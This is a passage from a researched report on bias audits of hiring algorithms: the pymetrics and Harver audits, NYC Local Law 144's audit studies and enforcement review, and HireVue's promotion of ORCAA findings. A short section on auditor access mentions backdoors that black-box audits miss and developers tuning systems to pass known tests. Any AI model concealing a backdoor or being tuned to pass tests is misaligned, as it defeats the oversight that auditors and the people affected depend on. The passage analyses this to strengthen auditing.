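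Wilson, Mislove and colleagues published all of these limits. They wrote the final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, without the company, but at its request they removed a section on how it trained its models. The conference paper, which four pymetrics employees co-wrote, includes a version of that section without the trade secrets. According to a footnote in the paper, the company did not alter the audit's methods or results.

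Opinions of the audit differed. Brookings considered it far more thorough than the audit of HireVue from the same period. But it noted that the auditors had disclosed no bias statistics for finished models, and argued that auditors should not generally assume good faith. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the audit as a case of a company meeting its obligations.

In HR Brew's *what does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Ryan Carrier, the director of ForHumanity, called the reports from pymetrics and HireVue "a consulting gig", arguing that the field had no independent standards or certified practitioners and that auditors fed their findings back to the company. ForHumanity had launched a certification course for AI auditors, so it stood to gain if people accepted his argument.

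The feedback to pymetrics seems a minor fault, because the auditors could publish whatever they found after the 30 days. The choice of question matters more. Wilson and colleagues say the audit succeeded "in no small part" because pymetrics had already adopted and documented practices that outsiders could check. A company that has done this is asking auditors to check the claim it is best prepared to support.

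### What happened to real applicants

Clients could learn from the audit that pymetrics tested its standard models before release, but not how those models went on to treat applicants. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) later studied this in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, under an agreement that gave pymetrics no power to edit or veto their work. Their data covered 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

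When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. That is an impact ratio of 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold for adverse impact. The company's own researchers had published a similar pooled analysis. But under US guidelines on discrimination, each job is assessed separately, so Bommasani and colleagues also analyzed the positions one by one. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if its ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% showed adverse impact, and those positions drew about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and those drew about 15% of applications from Asian applicants.

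Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity within one of them. Suppose a tool recommends 70% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 30% and 50% for finance jobs. If half of each group applies for each kind of job, the tool recommends 50% of each group overall, a ratio of 1. For finance jobs alone, the ratio is 0.6. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gave a similar example in HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) and said it was roughly the pattern they had found. In the pymetrics data, even sorting the positions into broad occupations revealed the problem only in architecture and engineering.

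These findings do not contradict the Northeastern audit. Before release, pymetrics tested each model on a large, mixed group of people who had already played the games. Wilson and colleagues had warned that this group might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job. They took some reassurance from the company's yearly checks on real applicants, but those checks were outside the audit's scope, so no independent party had confirmed that they worked.

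The newer study is also limited, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of who would have been good at the job. Adverse impact can start a legal investigation, but it does not prove that anyone broke the law.

The criterion can also be challenged. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) explains that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, but a crude test that will often flag harmless practices and miss ones that deserve scrutiny. For instance, a tool that recommends 90% of white applicants and 75% of Black applicants passes with a ratio of 0.83, although it rejects Black applicants two and a half times as often. With ten applicants in each group, a tool that selects six from one and four from the other fails with a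 ratio of 0.67, although the difference could easily be chance. The Northeastern auditors reasonably accepted the rule because US regulators had proposed it. Still, "meets the four-fifths rule" is a much weaker claim than "fair", and sales teams have a strong incentive to blur the difference.

### What the auditor may see

Access limits an audit just as firmly as the choice of question. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds:

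- With black-box access, the auditor can choose inputs and see the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some information about the inner workings, such as the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs.
- With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including the numerical weights it learned in training, and can train it further to see what it is capable of.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, source code, documents and the results of internal tests.

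Outside audits of the most advanced models have often relied on black-box access, which lets auditors only submit inputs and see the outputs. Auditors can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. They tend to miss failures that ordinary tests don't trigger, such as a backdoor (a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular input).

An auditor with black-box access also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model itself is safe or a filter blocked its answer. The distinction matters to a customer who plans to use the model without the filter. Explanations of why a system produced an output are often unreliable, too, if the auditor can see only outputs.

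A black-box test is also easier to game, because a developer who knows the test can change how the system responds to the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had, so a report of "no dangerous behavior" is incomplete unless it describes that access.

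But more access does not always produce a more useful answer. The Northeastern team read the source code, which few auditors of hiring tools get to do, and could confirm that the bias check ran as pymetrics described. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models. They worked mainly from scores and recommendations for real applicants, which revealed gaps that reading the code would not have shown. For a hospital that wants to know how a tool treats nurses, the records of past applicants for nursing jobs are probably more useful than the code.

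### The Harver summary

The pymetrics games are still on the market, and Harver, another hiring software company, now owns the platform, as General (2026) notes in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*. In July 2025 BABL AI, the audit firm whose staff wrote the assurance framework by Lam and colleagues, audited Harver's game-based tool for New York City's Local Law 144. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* has a short introduction followed by BABL AI's public summary.

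BABL AI gave the tool a pass in every category, but was open in its summary about how little that covers. As in Lam and colleagues' method, Harver ran the bias tests itself and BABL AI checked the evidence. The tests covered race and sex, but not nine other characteristics that BABL AI lists, including age and disability. Clients can change the score an applicant needs for a recommendation, but Harver tested only the default setting. BABL AI also states that it "did not certify that the model is 'bias-free'".

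The summary also discloses that the impact ratios for race leave out 317,513 applicants whose race Harver did not know. The ratios are based on the other 157,198, only a third of the people the tool assessed. The figures also pool applicants for different jobs. None of the ratios is below 0.91, and Black applicants had the highest selection rate of the main racial groups, whereas they had the lowest in the 2018–2022 data. The tool may well have improved, but pooled figures cannot show whether the problem with individual positions has gone away.

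BABL AI wrote its own criteria to match the law's requirements. Under one of them, a company must justify any impact ratio below 0.8, so a company with a ratio of 0.71 could pass if BABL AI accepted its explanation. BABL AI offers "reasonable assurance", the higher of the two levels that accountants use, that Harver tested properly and reported the results accurately, but not that the tool is fair.

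BABL AI also declined to say whether Local Law 144 applies to the tool, and audited it "as though" the law did. This was sensible, because the law covers tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's own judgment. Whether it applies therefore depends partly on how each employer uses the scores, which an auditor working for the vendor does not see. The pass is not a legal opinion, though an employer could mistake it for one.

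The introduction, written in the vendor's voice, encourages that misreading. It tells clients that the yearly audit "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant" and that the findings ensure the tools are "fair and unbiased". The auditor's disclaimers appear a few pages later.

### Choosing which figures to have checked

BABL AI models its reports partly on ISAE 3000, an accounting standard for checking information other than past financial accounts. Accountants have long used the same standard to check companies' sustainability reports, where the negotiation over scope is easy to see. A company that publishes a hundred environmental and social figures may pay an accountant to check ten of them. It might include the emissions from its own buildings and leave out those of its suppliers, which are often larger and harder to measure. It also chooses the level of assurance. The accountant's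 signed statement then appears in the same report as the ninety unchecked figures.

A newer standard, ISSA 5000, is specific to sustainability reports and applies to reporting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026. It covers both limited and reasonable assurance, and a company can still use it for only part of a report. EU law removes that choice for companies under its reporting rules, which must get assurance for the whole sustainability report, but it requires only limited assurance, the lighter of the two checks. The EU had planned to require reasonable assurance later. In early 2026 it dropped that step and exempted most of the companies it had meant to cover.

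### When a standard leaves room

A detailed standard can fail to reduce the room for negotiation, even though the parties no longer have to invent the criteria. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* shows how this happens with DNA software. Forensic laboratories use the software on samples that may contain DNA from several people, to estimate how strongly the evidence supports the idea that a suspect's DNA is in the mixture. Before a laboratory uses the software in criminal cases, it has to test how well the software works in that laboratory, and a US standard called ASB 018 sets requirements for these tests. The paper treats each laboratory's tests as an audit, although the laboratory is examining a tool it wants to use.

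The study first checked whether five published reports met the standard's formal requirements, and all five could pass as compliant. It then worked out what the standard was meant to achieve and compared the reports with that.

The most serious gap was the lack of limits on use. The software becomes less reliable as more people contribute to a sample or as the amount of DNA falls. Under ASB 018, a laboratory is meant to find where the software starts to fail and restrict its use accordingly. The laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. They mostly tested the software on its own, although an analyst's choices, such as how many contributors to assume, strongly affect the result. They also left out details that an outsider would need to check their claims.

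The researchers put much of the blame on the wording of ASB 018. It leaves important terms undefined, and a laboratory can do little or no testing and still follow its instructions to "address" or "consider" certain matters.

In some federal cases, judges have excluded the software's results because the sample fell outside the limits the laboratory had set. If a laboratory sets no limits, the defense can't make that argument. In another case, the judge counted compliance with the standards in favor of admitting the evidence. A laboratory could therefore be in a stronger position in court if it tested less. Five reports are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that ASB 018 permits it.

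AI auditing could easily have the same weakness. If a standard requires a company to "consider" bias against older applicants, the company can pass by holding a meeting about it.

### Good reasons for a narrow scope

Companies and auditors narrow audits to save money as well as to hide things. In the first ten months of 2020, pymetrics had more than 600 active client projects, and no auditor could have examined each model as closely as the Northeastern team examined one. But a vendor can save money without choosing the easy cases. Brookings suggests auditing a random sample, perhaps drawn separately from each type of model or job.

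Auditors also need questions they can answer. They can check whether a tool's code applies the four-fifths rule, but whether the tool is fair has no single answer, because people define fairness in several ways and some of the definitions are mathematically incompatible. The Northeastern auditors left out whether the games measure anything relevant to a job because, as computer scientists, they did not feel qualified to judge. Sometimes the auditor asks for the narrower scope. HireVue's chief data scientist told The Markup that the company's auditor had proposed looking at a single use case to keep the discussions concrete.

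Some jobs also have too little data for an auditor to report on them separately with any reliability. Bommasani and colleagues could assess fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants, because the others had too little data. Pooling similar jobs may be the best option in such cases, but that does not justify publishing only the pooled figure when the larger positions have enough applicants to be assessed separately.

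Trade secrets justify less than companies often claim. They are a good reason to stop an auditor from publishing source code, but not from reading it. The Northeastern team worked inside a virtual machine that pymetrics controlled, so the code and data never left that machine. Casper and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for large models, in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy it.

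The legal reason that pymetrics and its auditors gave for leaving out combinations of race and sex is weaker still. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics was interested in the subject, but US regulators did not require the comparison, and a company that chose a less accurate model to improve the result might have invited a lawsuit. That risk explains why pymetrics might hesitate to act on a bad figure, but not why the auditors could not calculate one. BABL AI's criteria now require these figures, and Harver supplied them.

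Buyers could negotiate too, although they seldom take part when the vendor and the auditor agree on the scope. In HCAMag, Bana advises employers to make selection rates for each position and demographic group a condition of the contract with the vendor. Bana also recommends that employers occasionally advance a small random sample of the applicants the tool would have rejected and see how they do. No auditor can get that information from the vendor's records, because rejected applicants rarely get the chance to show how well they would do the job.

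## What New York City's compulsory bias audits measured and missed

New York City's Local Law 144 sets some of the audit terms that pymetrics had to settle privately with its auditors. Covered employers must have an independent auditor calculate specified figures, and must publish them even if they are unfavorable. The city enacted the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, so its results give some idea of how far a legal requirement can correct the weaknesses of voluntary audits.

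### What employers must do

The duties fall on employers and employment agencies. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law applies if the job is based at least part of the time in a New York office, if the job is remote but attached to one, or if an employment agency in the city uses the tool. A vendor doesn't have to have its product audited, but it may commission an audit and share it with customers. If a Manhattan hospital used Sorter, the hospital would be responsible for the audit even if Sorter's maker had arranged it.

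Many tools fall outside the law. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool counts only if it uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce an output such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Even then, it counts only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way. A hospital would be exempt if it gave Sorter's score the same weight as an interview, or if it used Sorter only to search a database for people who had not applied.

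Before using a covered tool, the employer must post on its website the date of the latest audit, the date it starts using the tool, and a summary of the results. The summary must include the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown.

The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer need not provide one. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, objected to the wait in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the web page for the draft rule. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in its 2022 fiscal year, and said it needed data analytics to process them.

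Under DCWP's rule, an auditor is not independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, it also may not have an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor, or a financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, and nothing in its rule stops a vendor from choosing the auditor and paying the fee. In January 2023, one member of the public warned DCWP that auditors were businesses with economic interests and needed regulation, as financial auditors do. The final rule does not require auditors to be licensed, inspected or rotated.

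Local Law 144 "does not require any specific actions based on the results" of a bias audit, according to DCWP's answers to common questions. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although it could still face a claim under federal, state or city discrimination law, which other agencies enforce. The fines under Local Law 144 are for using a tool without the audit, the published summary or the notices. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that these fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant.

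### The three formulas

The auditor's calculations are simple:

- Selection rate = people in a group whom the tool selected ÷ people in that group who applied.
- Scoring rate = people in a group who scored above the median of all applicants ÷ people in that group who got a score.
- Impact ratio = a group's selection or scoring rate ÷ the highest such rate of any group.

The auditor calculates the ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. With the seven racial and ethnic categories in DCWP's example, this makes 23 ratios. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must then include a justification and the group's numbers.

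On paper, Local Law 144 improves on Sorter's one-page summary, because it would have required publishing both the 0.71 figure for Black women and the number of applicants whose sex or race was unknown.

DCWP gives an invented example of an employer that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". White applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58 and Asian women 0.33, both far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, yet the audit complies with the law. The 0.33 means very little, because it is based on only 12 women, 3 of whom scored above the median.

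A more serious flaw is that the scoring rate can hide disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the 200 applicants with the highest scores, and 150 of them are men, then 15% of the men and 5% of the women get interviews. That is a ratio of 0.33, and the audit would not show it.

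Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of the law's audits for *Auditing the Audits*. They call the median an unrealistic cut-off because employers set their own, and they recommend reporting disparities at every point in the range of scores. Before the rule was final, the audit firm Holistic AI also wrote to DCWP with concerns that scores bunched into two clusters could make the metric misleading.

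### Why so few audits appeared

Five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents, searching as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The study does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use a covered tool, or might have decided that its tool is out of scope. It might send its notices by email, or have put the documents somewhere the students did not find. It might also still be looking for an auditor, not have heard of the law, or have a finished audit that it has chosen to keep private.

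Some of those employers would be in violation and others would not, but nobody outside a company can tell which is the case. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". They could report how many employers showed that they had complied, but not how many had violated the law.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the law's definition of a covered tool, which depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's score. Each employer decides whether it is covered, and the law gives job seekers no formal way to challenge that decision.

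Employers also have a reason to decide that they are exempt. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for a single violation at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost far more, and a published audit might help to start one. An employer with a bad result can therefore keep it private by deciding that its tool was never covered, which has much the same effect on the public record as opinion shopping. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the study's 13 different reports were above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain such favorable figures.

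Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that some employers responded to the law by giving up the tools, even though nobody was enforcing it. Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the software. No law requires employers to disclose how their human recruiters treat different groups. One commenter on the draft rule argued that a recruiter who rejects a CV after ten seconds leaves no record to audit.

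In a separate study, Groves and colleagues examined the law from the auditors' side, using interviews and public comments on the draft rule. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary, auditors reported trouble getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law was open enough to interpretation that bad actors could pick favorable data or follow the wording in bad faith. Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of a covered tool and the decision to leave out age, disability and pregnancy.

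### What 116 audits contained

DCWP keeps no public collection of the audits, so Gerchick and five colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching employers', vendors' and auditors' websites for all those published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, where an audit means the results for one tool and one kind of job. Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI produced more than half of the reports. The researchers could find audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Two of the six worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so that others could check the work.

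Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. An auditor may pool these records from several employers, and an employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. DCWP adds that the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of position. The hospital could therefore start screening nurses with Sorter based on an audit of customer-service applicants at other companies. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much, if any, of the data in an employer's audit came from that employer.

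Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP has not defined that phrase or set any requirements for test data beyond an explanation of its source. An employer that never asks applicants about race or sex may also be able to use test data and so avoid measuring how its tool affected real applicants.

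In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so such an audit would give ratios close to 1 for any tool, however biased. In another audit, of an image analysis tool sold by HackerRank, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that results like these have any relationship to what the tools do in practice.

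They also found what they call "silent duplicates", identical results that appear more than once without explanation. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some underlying analyses of HireVue's tools. DCI had carried out all the audits with duplicates. The duplicates may be legitimate, since the law allows employers to pool data, and several employers that use one tool could properly share an analysis. But someone who finds four audits of a HireVue tool may take them for four separate checks.

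The published results were less consistently favorable than the earlier study suggests. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This is compatible with the finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If 4% of ratios were low and scattered at random, about 60% of audits with all 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. A single low ratio in a small group is therefore only weak evidence about whether a tool is biased, and so is an audit with no low ratios. All the low ratios were for race or for combinations of race and sex.

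Auditors did not apply the impact ratio formula consistently. The formula divides a group's rate by the highest rate of any group, so the result cannot exceed 1. But 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1, because the auditor had divided by a lower rate. This can hide a low ratio. A group with a selection rate of 45% has a ratio of 0.90 against a group with 50%, but only 0.75 against a group with 60%.

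Gerchick and colleagues also could not find the date on which the employer began using the tool in 86% of audits, although the law requires employers to disclose it. In 62%, they could not identify the job the tool was used for, which employers do not have to disclose. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of these appeared to use data from the same period as before. Employers and auditors often posted the new report at the old web address, so the earlier one disappeared.

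### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires a count of them but leaves them out of the ratios. DCWP does not let auditors infer the missing data, for example from names.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants of unknown race could affect the impact ratio. For example, if a tool selected 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the most successful group had a selection rate of 0.50, the reported impact ratio would be 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 0.90. That figure would exclude another 50 applicants who did not state their race.

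If all 50 belong to the group and the tool rejected them all, the group has 150 applicants and 45 selected, so its selection rate is 0.30 and its impact ratio is 0.60, the lower bound. If the tool instead selected all 50, the rate is 95 ÷ 150, or about 0.63, and the ratio is about 1.27, the upper bound. The published ratio of 0.90 is therefore compatible with either a large disadvantage or an advantage for the group.

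If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). Dividing these two limits by the highest group's rate gives the limits on the impact ratio.

Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios they could check had a lower bound below 0.8. This does not mean that 70% of the true ratios were below 0.8, because the method assumes that every applicant whose group is unknown belongs to the group being examined. That cannot be true of all groups at once, and Gerchick and colleagues say it is unlikely to hold in practice. The method also keeps the other groups' rates fixed.

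A milder assumption is that the unknown applicants are distributed among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If the group in the example makes up a fifth of the known applicants, only 10 of the 50 unknown people belong to it. The lower bound on its rate is then 45 ÷ 110, or about 0.41, which gives a ratio of 0.82. Across the real audits, this assumption reduced the share of ratios with a lower bound below 0.8 from 70% to 28%.

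The result depends heavily on the choice of assumption, so people who cite the 70% should mention the 28%. Gerchick and colleagues prefer the wider bounds because their reading of other research suggests that people who withhold their race are not distributed like everyone else. But the 28% is a worst case, since it assumes the tool rejected all the unknown members of the group.

A vendor could narrow the range without asking anyone's race. It usually knows how many applicants of unknown race its tool selected, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing their selection rate. Suppose the tool selected 25 of the 50. The ratio is lowest, at 0.72, if all 25 rejected applicants belong to the group and none of the selected ones do. It is highest, at 1.12, if the reverse is true.

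| What is known or assumed about the 50 applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 belong to the group | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| 10 of the 50 belong to the group | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Any number belong to the group, but the tool selected exactly 25 of the 50 | 0.72 | 1.12 |

### What vendors and auditors claimed

When the law took effect, some news outlets wrongly reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". Vendors and auditors made similar claims about their audits.

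One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". Gerchick and colleagues found no figures in the public version for how many applicants were in each group or how many were missing. Readers therefore lacked the numbers needed to check the vendor's claim, even for the few biases the law covers.

The audit firm Warden AI published a dashboard for Beamery, a recruitment software vendor, that rated results green, yellow or red. Every result was green, meaning "clear", although the audit relied entirely on test data. That data may have been sound, but buyers can't tell from the color whether the tool did well with real applicants or with a set assembled for the test.

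BABL AI gave Eightfold's matching tool a "pass" on various audit standards in reports where most of the applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit with a "fail" in any respect. This may be because clients fix problems before the audit ends or keep failed audits private, or because the criteria are easy to meet. As in the Harver summary, a pass probably means that the company tested and disclosed what the law requires, not that the tool is unbiased.

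### Recommendations from the studies

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future audit laws. Several would make audits easier to find and compare. Employers would file each audit with the regulator, which would publish it in a central collection, and old audits would stay available when new ones appeared. Each audit would follow a standard machine-readable format and include the tool's version number, the date of first use and the period the data covers.

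Other proposals concern the measurements. Auditors would get more access to the tools and examine more kinds of discrimination, including by age and disability. They would explain how they pooled the data, report results at the cut-offs employers use, and publish bounds on how much missing data could change the results.

They also want published rules for turning figures into an overall verdict, so auditors can't invent their own meaning for "pass". That seems better than banning verdicts, because job seekers and purchasing officers need a conclusion, and vendors will supply one if auditors don't.

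The biggest recommended change for employers is to register a compliant audit with the regulator before using a tool. The regulator would then have a list of employers to check, although an employer could still claim that its tool was exempt. Wright and colleagues say legislators need to consider how much discretion to give the companies they regulate and how little job seekers can do with published figures alone. Gerchick and colleagues concede that even all ten changes would probably not be enough. Their study leaves out accreditation for auditors and ways to prevent opinion shopping, which they consider important but outside its scope.

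### The state checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the review found DCWP had not designed or carried out an effective enforcement system.

DCWP reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts. These potential cases concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law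 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The 17 are potential problems, and they are not necessarily spread across 17 companies. But they probably understate how poor compliance was, because DCWP took the 32 names from publications by Cornell University and the ACLU that listed employers with audits. Everyone on the list had at least tried to comply, and neither review could find an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing.

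DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Job seekers would also have trouble complaining about a tool that nobody had disclosed.

DCWP had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for investigations and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. The Comptroller found that DCWP had not used the workbook or consulted the office when judging possible violations. Wright and colleagues had earlier written that the law gave DCWP no power to start investigations on its own. The Comptroller disagreed, finding that DCWP could look for violations proactively but rarely did.

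DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Few complaints and a superficial review of 32 companies are a weak basis for the first claim. DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training, and stronger reviews of bias audits, and said it would monitor whether employers get the audits every year.

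DCWP declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller found, so the public may never learn how many of the 17 were actual violations. Timko and Schmidt, who give the fullest account of this reply, work for DCI, which sells these audits and did the ones with the silent duplicates. DCI would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account is consistent with DLA Piper's.

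### What had changed by late 2026

DCWP became a stronger agency in 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave it more money and staff, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, had run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. It also has a new Research and Analytics Division. Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), expected more aggressive enforcement and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

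Enforcement of Local Law 144 itself shows less sign of change. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt mentioned no fines and still said enforcement could tighten if DCWP acted on the Comptroller's recommendations. That month, the city's web page for the law, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, explained what people could report, linked to a complaint form, and still said that DCWP "will begin enforcement" in July 2023.

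The rule on hiring tools seems to be unchanged. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) does not include it among the rules the agency plans to write or amend between July 2026 and June 2027. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, but the study does not add to employers' duties.

Other states have regulated hiring tools without requiring bias audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and has required them to tell employees when they use it. Connecticut's act, which draws on Local Law 144 and takes effect in October 2027, requires written notices instead of bias audits. Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination claims. Employers will therefore have a reason to pay for tests that no law requires, on terms they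 negotiate with the tester.

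## How audit reports are turned into advertising

An advertisement can misrepresent an audit even when the audit was good. It may present a finding about one component as a finding about the whole product, or leave out the date of the test and any conditions the auditor attached. It may also use a certificate for how a company manages its work to claim that the company's product is safe. HireVue is a useful case study because it released documents from two audits as well as the press releases that promoted them.

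### What ORCAA examined

HireVue sells recorded video interviews and short games for assessing applicants. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit, complained to the FTC that the company's use of AI to assess interviews was unfair and deceptive (Kahn, 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*). HireVue said it had done nothing illegal. In April and May 2020, Cathy O'Neil's firm ORCAA audited some of the company's algorithms for fairness and bias.

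ORCAA's eight-page *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (December 15, 2020) describes an audit of one use case, the "pre-built" assessments that employers used for early-career applicants, including students. The software scored applicants on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving, and ranked them. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest.

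ORCAA wrote that its review "was not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms". The review left out custom assessments, which predict results that a particular client cares about, such as sales. ORCAA also warned that the use case it examined was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". ORCAA had contributed to this by encouraging HireVue to pick a "challenging" case that would raise hard questions about fairness.

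ORCAA examined whether the software's scores matched those that trained human reviewers would have given, or that applicants would have earned in psychometric tests, while meeting fair-hiring standards. It concluded that they did. This is a narrower question than whether people with high scores turn out to be good at the job, because software that closely matches human reviewers' scores will also reproduce their mistakes.

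ORCAA called the audit "an extended conversation". Its staff interviewed HireVue's teams, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants, then reviewed how HireVue builds and tests its models. The eight-page report explains HireVue's rule for releasing a model. If tests show adverse impact that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice, HireVue does not release the assessment. If the evidence is inconclusive, it advises clients not to reject anyone based on the scores. The report gives no impact ratios for HireVue's applicants, so readers cannot judge the results of applying this rule.

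ORCAA also listed 20 steps to address the concerns people had raised. HireVue had completed or started six before the audit and had completed four since. The other ten were planned or in progress, including research into whether an applicant's accent affects the score. ORCAA had not checked any of this but "accepted HireVue's assurances".

One of the completed steps shows why a check would have been useful. The software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little speech or were inaudible. Minority applicants gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know", so their videos went to humans more often. HireVue confirmed that its training data contained enough short answers, then let the software score them, which closed this gap. But ORCAA did not report these applicants' new scores. An answer like "I don't know" presumably gets a low score, so it is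 unclear whether the change helped them.

### What HireVue announced

HireVue (2021) published the result on January 12, under a headline claiming that it "leads the industry" in transparent and ethical AI for hiring. The release quoted one sentence from ORCAA's audit, "The assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but replaced "The" with HireVue's name in square brackets. ORCAA was referring to the pre-built assessments for early-career applicants. The brackets properly signal an edit, but few readers would guess that the original sentence was about one product line.

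The release did mention that ORCAA had audited an assessment for early-career candidates, but called it "a representative use case", although ORCAA had warned that it might not be. HireVue may have meant only that it had built the assessment by its usual method, which the same sentence mentions. The phrase would still mislead an employer shopping for a custom assessment.

| | ORCAA's description | HireVue's release |
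|---|---|---|
| Product | Pre-built assessments for early-career applicants | HireVue assessments, with a "representative" use case |
| When the audit took place | April and May 2020 | No date |
| Unfinished work | Ten steps planned or in progress | The two firms "will continue to collaborate" |
| Who checked the fixes | Nobody outside HireVue | No mention |
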